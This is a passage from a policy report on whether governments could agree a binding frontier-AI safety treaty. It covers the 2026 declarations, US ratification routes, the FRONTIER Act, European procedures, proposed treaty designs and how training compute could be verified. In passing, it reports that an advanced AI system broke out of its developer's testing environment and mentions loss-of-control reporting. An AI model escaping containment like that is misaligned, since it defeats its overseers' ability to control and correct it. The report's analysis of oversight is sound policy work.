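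But governments have been taking first steps since 2023. They identified the danger at Bletchley, agreed to work on thresholds at Seoul and dropped the subject in Paris in 2025. CeSIA describes the declaration's contents correctly, and a treaty would need the same groundwork, as the declaration's defenders say. Their argument would be more convincing if the signatories had said when the common framework would be ready and what would happen to a model that failed its tests.

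### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

The United States built a coalition around supply chains while other governments wrote texts on safety. The Pax Silica Declaration had seven signatories on 12 December 2025: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom. The Japanese foreign ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the “Pax Silica Summit”* (2025) records the signing ceremony. The declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

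Reports differ on how many parties had joined Pax Silica at each stage. For the same week in June, Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports nine new parties and MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports ten new countries. Pax Silica has also produced several texts with different signatories, which makes it easy to confuse them.

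The original *Pax Silica Declaration* uses milder verbs than the Paris text. In the Government of Lithuania's copy, the signatories "recognize", "believe", "encourage" and "endeavor". Frontier models appear only in a list of products on which the signatories might cooperate, alongside software and network infrastructure.

A second text from June bears more directly on a safety treaty. Signatories of the Japanese foreign ministry's *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can "test, deploy, and scale" AI. Thirty-five countries signed it, ten more than had joined Pax Silica itself by August. MLex summarises it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That is a fair summary of its spirit, but the text contains no rejection of safety rules or call to repeal them. A government could sign it and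 still support mandatory testing of frontier models, although Washington would probably bring up its signature.

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November is more ambitious. According to the State Department's account, relayed in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories agreed on a common framework for identifying what they need to protect. It covers sensitive technology, including software, materials, know-how and manufacturing capacity that a hostile state could steal or buy, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and data systems. The signatories committed to working together to safeguard both, called for stronger enforcement of their national protections and proposed five working groups, including one on "pro-innovation policy frameworks" and another on security and resilience.

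Security here means protection from theft, disruption and economic pressure. The State Department's account includes no duty to test a model before release or to report that one has escaped its developer's control. The declaration also does not create a common list of controlled technologies or binding export restrictions, according to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese news report drawing on the Financial Times. The United States has therefore kept even its own coalition voluntary, so its reluctance to take on treaty obligations extends beyond safety rules.

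The same report, from 16 November, said Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within the week. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still counted only the United States and nine partners as signatories. The article is weak evidence that the Europeans held back, because it is a Chinese official newspaper's attack on an "exclusive small circle".

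Some EU governments fear that Washington's rules are too broad and could limit their freedom to regulate technology, according to 凤凰网. The Commission had signed the original declaration for the EU in June, but stressed that it was not legally binding (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). France was among the loudest sceptics and saw the project as an attempt to "colonize Europe", a phrase Tao quotes from Euronews in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (2026). Tao writes for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in transatlantic quarrels, but the objection is consistent with France's absence from the San Francisco list.

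### Which governments signed which texts

The table below groups governments by the autumn texts they signed. It uses the Finnish president's list of 21 September, the Dutch government's list of 10 November and the State Department's list for the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) gives the same ten names as the State Department.

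| Governments | Call for control (21 September) | Paris (9 November) | San Francisco (15 November) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Netherlands, Norway | Yes | Yes | No |
| Australia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan, United Kingdom | No | Yes | Yes |
| Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye; European Commission | Yes | No | No |
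| France, Sierra Leone | No | Yes | No |
| India, Israel, Qatar, South Korea, United States | No | No | Yes |

No government signed all three texts, although the Netherlands would be the first if it joined the San Francisco text. The United States fits its critics' description, since it signed on supply chains but stayed out of both safety texts. Several of its partners, however, backed both kinds of text. Half of the San Francisco signatories had also signed one of the safety texts. Finland, Germany, the Netherlands and the EU all supported the September call and had joined the original Pax Silica Declaration by June.

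For most of these governments, supply-chain cooperation with Washington is compatible with common safety rules. This moderately improves the prospects for a treaty, because a government could join one without leaving the American coalition. But Washington already has these countries' cooperation on chips and minerals without having offered anything on safety in return, and none of the published texts makes either conditional on the other.

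The United Kingdom and Japan, both close American allies, signed in Paris six days before they signed in San Francisco. The British government had refused to sign the 2025 Paris declaration, saying it was too vague and did not address national security. The 2026 text deals directly with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, which suggests that Britain's earlier objections were sincere and not just a way of siding with Washington.

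Neither country was on the September list, nor was France. The September call is the only one of the three texts to raise the possibility of a new international institution, so these governments may want common evaluations but be wary of creating a body that could verify them. Norway and Finland may also simply have gathered signatures quickly from leaders they knew, and the lists alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

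The countries with the most leverage over chip-making have different records in the table. The Netherlands signed both safety texts, Japan signed one and South Korea signed neither. Taiwan is on none of the lists. A plan to use chip-making equipment and memory as bargaining power for a safety treaty would need these four to act together, and nothing in their records suggests they are preparing to.

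### Why Washington says no

American officials have given several reasons for rejecting global rules, some stronger than others. Vance's reason in February 2025 was economic. He called AI a technology that demands the opposite of caution, and the administration promised to "make every effort to encourage pro-growth AI policies", as IAPP reports. This is an argument against heavy regulation, but it does not rule out a treaty that covers only the few companies training the most powerful models.

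Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made a more general objection in September 2025, when he told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". His objection is to who makes the rules, so weaker or narrower rules would not answer it. It applies most strongly to the institution that the September call asks UN members to explore. A treaty in which each government enforced agreed standards at home would meet part of the objection, which may be one reason the Paris text leaves standards to national authorities.

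At the India summit, Kratsios added that "use-case and sector-specific regulation best allows adoption", according to MeriTalk. On this view, the regulator that already oversees medical devices should oversee medical AI, and likewise in other sectors. This is sensible for a system that reads X-rays but works less well for a frontier model, which is not confined to any sector and can cause harm during training, before any hospital or bank has bought it.

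Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign, as Stanciuc reports. Sending a cabinet member suggests that the administration wanted to hear what its allies and its own companies were agreeing to, and perhaps to influence it. His attendance is not evidence that the administration was close to signing.

American companies also split, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signing while Google and Meta did not. Of the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute, only Microsoft is on the official list. Other governments can therefore get promises from some American developers when Washington does not sign, but not from most of the big hardware owners. A company can also withdraw its promise at any time.

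## What ratification would take in Washington, Brussels and other capitals

The United States can make a binding international agreement as a treaty with the Senate's consent, as an agreement that both chambers of Congress approve, or as an agreement on the president's authority alone. Each counts as a treaty under the Vienna Convention, so other countries could hold the United States to any of them. The president always conducts the negotiations and decides whether to give the country's final consent, so no majority in Congress can ratify an AI treaty that the president doesn't want.

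### Three ways to bind the United States

The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, or 67 votes if all 100 vote. The House of Representatives does not vote on treaties. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president may still decline to ratify the treaty afterward.

A treaty approved this way has the same rank as a federal statute, but courts would not necessarily enforce it against a company. In Medellín v. Texas (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. A clause obliging governments to make developers test their models would almost certainly need such a law, since someone has to define the tests, pay the inspectors and set the penalties. Supporters would therefore need 67 senators for the treaty and then majorities in both chambers for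 the law.

A congressional-executive agreement needs only majorities in both chambers, although opponents in the Senate can usually require 60 votes to end debate. Congress can approve the text afterwards or authorise the president in advance to negotiate within set limits. The United States joined its current trade agreement with Mexico and Canada this way. The same bill can approve the agreement and impose the duties on companies. Some senators object that this bypasses their chamber's special role, but Congress has done it even for arms control, approving the 1972 interim agreement on American and Soviet missiles by joint resolution.

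A president can make a sole executive agreement without a congressional vote, but has to report it to Congress. The agreement rests on the president's existing powers, chiefly over diplomacy and the armed forces. It could cover the exchange of test results or joint work between government laboratories, but it could not create new duties for OpenAI or Google unless a statute already gave the government power to impose them. A president can also arrange a hotline alone. The White House took steps in September towards one with China for reporting incidents, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) welcomes them.

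A later president could leave any of the three fairly easily. Jimmy Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without asking the Senate, and the Supreme Court declined to stop him. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. For NATO, Congress has tried to prevent this with a 2023 law that bars a president from leaving without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has tested the law.

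A president who withdrew from an AI agreement could not repeal the statute implementing it, so American developers would still have to test their models until Congress changed the law. A congressional-executive agreement therefore looks like the best fit for a safety agreement that mainly regulates companies. It needs fewer senators' votes than a treaty and puts the duties into domestic law at the same time. If the text also limited military AI, senators would have a stronger case for insisting on a treaty, which needs 67 votes.

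### The White House accord

The Trump administration has so far preferred a non-binding arrangement. On 29 September 2026 the president signed a one-page accord at the White House with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to set up "robust internal controls", hire an independent external auditor to check them, and create a board committee to review the results.

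Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports that it has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, welcomed the auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of to the companies' leaders. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, replied to critics that existing laws would punish negligent companies. Those laws mostly apply after the damage has happened, so they help little if it is irreversible.

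The accord allows for later legislation that would make the companies' promised steps compulsory. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation needs binding enforcement or federal oversight. Even with that backing, other governments could not rely on the accord, because the United States made no promise to them in it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, is much closer to what a safety treaty would require. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). One of them, Erin Houchin, pointed out that an advanced system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

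The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places more duties on larger developers. A "large" developer, with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, must also submit to assessment by an outside body that the Department of Commerce has licensed.

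The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend or restrict the development, internal use or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days. The Secretary could renew a final order based on new findings.

A treaty partner would want to read the bill's definitions closely. The bill counts a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident as catastrophic, a much lower bar than the mass death that most treaty proposals are meant to prevent. But it judges a company's precautions adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, a trade-off that a treaty banning certain capabilities outright would not allow. The bill also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity. Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower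 it, so Congress would have to amend the law if treaty parties agreed on a lower one.

The bill has made little progress. In September it was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unless it is enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that it grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which also dealt with international cooperation and was opposed by groups representing industry, civil society and labour. One point of contention was a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, according to Mollenkamp, who covered the draft for CQ-Roll Call. The July bill still overrides state rules on the subjects it covers. The advocacy group ARI prefers it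 to the draft but still wants critical changes (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's proposals

In October Politico published a different bill, which Anthropic had been sharing confidentially with congressional offices. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

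Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some ideas were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and accepts that a company asks for less than its ideal, but thinks that offering such terms as a starting point shows what Anthropic would settle for.

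Sacks objected that the same draft would cover too many companies. He warned that the draft, which set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Both criticisms can be right, because a law can cover too many companies and still give the government too little power over the dangerous ones.

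Dario Amodei went further in his own name in a November essay. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators working inside the companies. The legislation would also set "speed limits" to keep AI systems from fully taking over the development of their successors, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps develop the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In an earlier plan, from September, he wanted democratic governments to govern the pace of AI together with industry, and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

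*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Sacks called them "regulatory capture" (*AI leaders beg*, Axios, 2026), meaning that a leading company was writing rules that would protect it from competitors. The charge is plausible if the rules apply at a low threshold, since Anthropic can afford compliance staff and a start-up may not be able to. It is weaker against a speed limit on the strongest models, which would slow the leaders and give everyone else time to catch up. It doesn't fit the FRONTIER Act well either, because that bill puts its heaviest duties on the few companies rich enough to bear them.

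### What the midterms changed

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and the new Congress takes office in January 2027. The party flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts, according to Associated Press counts reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The morning after the vote, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) suggested the party might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House.

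On those early figures, the Democrats could pass a bill through the House on their own, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to end debate on it and 11 to consent to a treaty. Overriding a veto would also take 11 Republican senators, plus 29 Republicans in the House, if everyone voted. All these counts assume that every Democrat supports the measure.

The president keeps his veto (Revell, 2026, *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*), and he alone decides whether to open talks with other governments. According to *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* (Bracy, 2026), the new Democratic majority will get committee chairs and subpoena power. It can summon company executives, hold hearings on a treaty and include an authorisation to negotiate one in a larger bill. If Trump declined to use the authorisation, the next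 president could use it after taking office in January 2029.

A domestic law is more likely than a treaty. Hashim expects Congress to pass a frontier AI bill in early 2027 and thinks Trump might even sign it, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). That article summarises a column by Casey Newton, who is less confident because Congress promised to regulate social media after 2016 and never passed anything significant. Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) suggests that the elections could bring a federal standard and closer ties to Europe. The midterms make a treaty somewhat more likely in the long run, mainly by improving the chances of a federal standard, but a treaty before 2029 is still not likely.

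### Signing a treaty before the law exists

A country without a federal law on frontier AI can sign a treaty that requires one and use the time before ratification to pass the law. If it ratified first, it would be in breach until its legislature acted. American administrations therefore usually delay ratification until the necessary law is in place.

It is easier to pass a domestic law first and join the treaty afterwards. In 2013 the Obama administration joined the Minamata Convention, a treaty on mercury pollution, without a vote in Congress, arguing that existing American law was enough to comply with it. If Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act, a president could make the same argument for an AI treaty, as long as the treaty was no stricter than the Act. Ratification would then need no further vote in Congress, though senators would probably complain.

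State law offers a partial substitute. California passed a law on audit standards in September, as The News International notes, and several leading developers have their headquarters there. But a treaty commitment that relied on California's law would depend on a state legislature that had made no promise to other countries. A company could also train its models in Texas, and a federal law could override state rules.

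### The European Union

The EU's formal ratification process is slower but faces less political resistance. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the Commission proposes talks, and the Council, made up of national ministers, authorises them, sets the negotiating instructions and later approves signature. Because the European Parliament helps make EU law on AI, it must consent by a majority of votes cast before the Council can conclude an AI treaty. The Council usually decides by qualified majority, meaning at least 55 per cent of member states representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population.

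It is hard to say whether the EU could join without its member states. The EU has exclusive power to conclude a treaty that could affect common EU rules, as with the Council of Europe's AI convention. A frontier safety treaty would likewise overlap with the AI Act where it covered companies selling models in Europe. But it might also cover research done before a system reaches the market, which the AI Act largely exempts, or defence and intelligence, which remain the responsibility of member states.

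Adding those subjects would probably produce a "mixed" agreement, which the EU and all 27 members must each ratify under their own rules. That can take years. The EU's trade agreement with Canada, signed in 2016 after the Belgian region of Wallonia had held it up, still lacked approval from several national parliaments in 2025. Most of it has applied provisionally since 2017, however, and the parts of an AI treaty within the EU's own powers could also apply provisionally. Negotiators who want a quick start therefore have a reason to leave defence out, although the treaty would then lose most of its reach over governments.

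### London, Ottawa and Tokyo

In the United Kingdom, the government ratifies treaties, but it must first lay them before Parliament for 21 sitting days. Parliament need not vote in favour, though the House of Commons can block ratification by voting against it, repeatedly if necessary. The House of Lords can only object. A treaty does not change British law by itself, so Parliament would have to pass an act before inspectors could enter a laboratory without the owner's consent.

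Canada's rules are looser still. The cabinet decides whether to ratify a treaty, and under a 2008 policy it normally puts the treaty before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days first. But the federal parliament cannot use a treaty to legislate on provincial matters, such as most contract and employment law. The federal government would have to show that safety rules for frontier models fall within federal powers, or persuade the provinces to adopt them.

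Japan's cabinet needs approval from the Diet, the national parliament, for any treaty that requires new laws or spending or is politically important. If the two houses disagree, or the upper house fails to act within 30 days, the lower house's decision stands. A government with a secure lower-house majority can therefore ratify fairly quickly.

Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom have no obstacle comparable to the 67 votes needed in the US Senate. A government there with a working majority can generally ratify what it has signed, so the lack of ratification of the Council of Europe's convention in all three countries reflects their priorities more than their constitutions.

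### The trade dispute over EU digital rules

The United States and the EU have been arguing since early 2025 over whether European rules for technology companies are protectionist. In a memorandum that February, Trump told officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations aimed at American firms. In their joint statement on trade of August 2025, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the Commission maintained that its digital laws were not up for negotiation. Within days Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

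In December 2025 the Commission fined Musk's social network X €120 million for breaking EU rules on online platforms. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed those rules, and four European campaigners from entering the United States.

Most of this concerns social media, app stores and competition, but AI has also come up, less prominently. Bloomberg reported that in April 2025 the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission objecting to its draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Washington could present any European demand for binding safety rules as another trade barrier, and the threat to restrict chips would worry governments whose companies depend on American processors.

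A treaty could, in principle, ease the dispute. The American complaint is that Europe writes rules that burden American companies. If the United States helped to write the rules and they applied equally to French, Chinese and American developers, the charge of discrimination would be much weaker. But an administration that objects to the rules themselves has little reason to accept that deal, and the EU may be reluctant to reopen its AI law in talks with a government that is threatening tariffs.

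### What companies have asked for

Companies rarely lobby on a treaty itself, but they lobby heavily on the domestic laws it would depend on. They often ask for less regulation in their lobbying documents than in their public statements. In 2022 OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its general-purpose systems should not count as "high-risk" under the AI Act merely because someone could put them to a high-risk use. Time magazine obtained the paper in 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive was touring the world calling for regulation. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. In its leaked bill, Anthropic also asked Congress for less than Amodei does in his essays.

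European industry has lobbied in a similar direction. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and the French developer Mistral, asked the EU to delay key parts of the AI Act for two years. ASML is one of the firms that give Europe its bargaining power over chips, and these firms may not want governments to use that power to push for stricter rules.

Political spending has not reliably bought results. Musk spent nearly half a billion dollars on the 2026 elections, and he and the political committees that back the AI industry got almost nothing in return, by Newton's account. Companies would probably have the most influence over a treaty during drafting, when few voters are watching and a few words about thresholds or audits can decide whether a rule has any effect.

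### What the public says

The broadest survey evidence comes from *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie et al., 2025), a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and KPMG. Seventy per cent thought AI needed regulation. When asked what kinds they expected, 76 per cent chose international laws and 69 per cent chose regulation by their own government. Respondents could support several kinds, so the figures don't show that people would prefer a treaty to national rules.

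Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports how far people in 25 countries trusted various powers to regulate the use of AI effectively. The survey, conducted in early 2025, covered 3,605 adults in the United States and more than 28,000 people elsewhere. In the median country, 55 per cent trusted their own government, 53 per cent the EU, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Among Americans, 44 per cent trusted their own country and 47 per cent did not. Trust was higher among Republicans (54 per cent) than Democrats (36 per cent).

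These answers suggest that a regime with European involvement would start with more public trust abroad than one that Washington ran alone. They do not measure support for a treaty, since a person may trust the EU to regulate well and still not want its rules at home.

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults in the United States in April and May 2025 for *Reward, Risk, and Regulation*. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. On developing the technology, 42 per cent favoured working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, and 14 per cent wanted the United States to work alone. The coalition question covered advancing AI, not accepting common limits on it.

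Concern persisted into autumn 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 22 September, which The News International cites, three quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage.

None of these surveys asked Americans whether the Senate should consent to a binding AI treaty, and support might fall once opponents emphasised its cost or argued that China would cheat. Even broad public support might not secure the Senate's consent, because 34 senators can block a treaty. In principle, they could all come from the 17 least populous states, where about 7 per cent of Americans live.

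Polls are also a poor measure of how much people care. Hashim, who welcomed the November results, wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. A senator can safely ignore a view that 80 per cent of voters hold if hardly any of them will base their vote on it.

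## Proposed treaty designs and how compliance would be checked

The most detailed designs for a treaty on frontier models come from researchers and campaigners, not governments. They differ on questions that negotiators would have to settle first, such as whether China should join and whether the aim is to make frontier development safer or to stop it.

### Four designs compared

O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) comes closest to proposing a treaty between liberal democracies. The United States and its allies would hold frontier developers on their territory to common safety standards and share the benefits of AI with members that would otherwise miss out. They would also keep advanced chips and cloud computing from states that do not join. A central organisation would publish the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies could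 join.

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a looser arrangement in 2023, called jurisdictional certification. An international body would check whether a country's rules for civilian AI met an agreed standard, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from countries that failed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) applies a similar idea to hardware, so that a state without certified rules for frontier models could not import advanced chips. The US once planned a rule similar in form, due to take effect in May 2025, that would have sorted every country into one of three groups for access to American chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. But it favoured close allies regardless of their safety rules, and the Trump administration dropped it.

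The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. It expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity if companies build it with anything like today's methods. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* sets out a ban in 15 articles. A later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would put a council led by the United States and China in charge. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

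*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes an agreement with the same aim but does not assume that either superpower joins at the start. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware, software and services with outsiders, and would jointly increase the penalties with each red line an outsider crossed.

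| | Chips for Peace | Certification | Superintelligence ban | Middle-power coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The United States and its allies, then most states that accept the terms | Any state whose rules pass | As many states as possible, including China | At first, states with a fifth of world GDP and population |
| Trigger | Dangerous capabilities found in tests | An international standard, still to be written | Training compute | Red lines for AI research and development |
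| Main duty | Regulate frontier developers at home | Keep national rules up to standard | Ban large training runs and some research | Accept the ban's checks and restrict trade with outsiders |
| Verification | Inspections, peer review, national intelligence | Audits of national regulation | Chip registers, resident inspectors, inspections on demand | Same as the superintelligence ban |
| Penalty | Expulsion and loss of chips | Loss of export markets or chip imports | Sanctions, loss of hardware, force as a last resort | Sanctions rising to full isolation, force in extreme cases |
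| What members gain | Chips, access to AI models, aid | Trade and chips | Safety from superintelligence, supervised use of chips | Safety from superintelligence, shared cost of retaliation |

Chips for Peace requires the least of governments that want to keep developing AI, but it depends on the United States. Pax Silica resembles O'Keefe's third commitment but lacks the first two.

The middle-power agreement could start without the United States, but democracies would struggle to meet its population condition. The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people. They would need India, or several other large countries, and would have to decide how democratic a member must be. While the United States stayed out, members would also have to restrict the American AI services their companies use, and the US government could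 retaliate against them one at a time. By the proposal's own account, even full economic isolation may not stop a superpower that believes superintelligence is within reach.

### Where to set the threshold

A compute threshold is a limit on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so a treaty can apply before a dangerous model exists. The idea dates back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which contains a draft treaty that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

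Proposed treaties differ widely in how much computation they would allow for training a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a limit. The strictest is MIRI's, which bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Two others set the limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher. MIRI's limit would have ruled out some existing models. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. If the United States enacted the FRONTIER Act, which has a threshold of 10^26, it would still be far from complying with MIRI's treaty.

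Any fixed threshold also allows more capable models over time as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by about two thirds a year. If that continues, a model that takes 10^24 operations today will take 10^22 in a little over four years. MIRI's draft therefore lets the head of its agency change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the agency's council must agree for the change to last beyond 30 days.

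O'Keefe's design avoids the problem by having models tested for dangerous capabilities before release. This measures danger more directly and doesn't restrict harmless large models. But the developer has already trained the model by then, and someone could steal it or use it inside the company. All four designs impose controls before any incident occurs, although a serious incident might be what persuades governments to negotiate.

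### One training run, from notice to penalty

If MIRI's draft treaty were in force and a developer in Canada planned a training run of 5 × 10^23 operations, Article IV would require the Canadian government to report the run in advance to the International Superintelligence Agency, which the treaty would create. A run of that size is below the level the treaty bans but above 10^22 operations, where reporting starts. The report would have to include all the training code and an estimate of the number of operations, and agency staff would need supervised access to the data.

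The agency has 30 days to respond, and silence counts as approval. But it can extend the review any number of times, and Canada's only remedy is to appeal to the agency's director or its Executive Council.

The developer then trains the model in a data centre that Canada has declared to the agency. Inspectors may be on site, along with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. The agency can ask for checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and for the finished model. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The draft does not define "worrisome", and the Paris Call has a similar gap. A company with a lot of money at stake would probably fight such an order, but under the draft only governments can raise a dispute.

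If the developer secretly continues past 10^24 operations and Canada discovers this, Canada must stop the run and report it. If another member suspects it first, Canada has 36 hours to acknowledge that member's complaint and five days to explain. The Executive Council can then approve a "challenge inspection" by majority vote, and Canada must open the site within 24 hours to inspectors whom both governments have accepted.

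If the Council finds a violation, it can demand closer monitoring, require Canada to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. Few democracies seem likely to ratify that clause. MIRI bases it on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one in any ordinary sense. The Charter also overrides other treaties that conflict with it.

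Under Chips for Peace, Canada's own regulator would handle the whole case. Experts from the central organisation and other members would assess the regulator's work, much as governments already review one another's controls on money laundering. A member that kept failing would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software. That would be a heavy penalty for most countries, but not for the United States, because its companies design most of the chips.

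The proposals also differ on how a member could leave. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or disable them permanently. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) suggests four months for an agreement between the NATO countries and China. The fastest large data centre so far took about four months to complete, so Finke argues that a longer notice period could leave members unable to respond in time if a country outside the agreement suddenly started building one. But a state could leave Finke's agreement with all its chips, so the shorter period makes it much easier to break out.

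### What inspectors could check now

Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring the chips that governments have declared, and finding undeclared ones. They consider the first two feasible with current technology and expect the third to fail first.

New chips are fairly easy to track because so few places make them. Scher guesses that about three factories produce all the main processors for AI (*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, 2025). Inspectors there could record each chip as it left, and a registry could show which data centre it went to. MIRI's draft would have governments list the location, type and serial number of the chips in every large cluster, update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

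Inspectors can also monitor a declared data centre by fairly crude means. They can count the chips, watch the building and, if they are not satisfied, have the operator cut the power. The difficulty is to let useful work continue while ruling out forbidden training. Scher describes several methods, all at an early stage:

- Inspectors could limit the data that groups of chips exchange. Large training runs need constant communication between chips, while answering users' questions needs little. The method would weaken if developers learned to train well over slow connections.
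- An operator could hand over records of its work, and inspectors could rerun a small part elsewhere to see whether the results match.
- The chips could report what they are doing. But a government that owns the chips can tamper with them, and current chips are not secure enough to prevent that.

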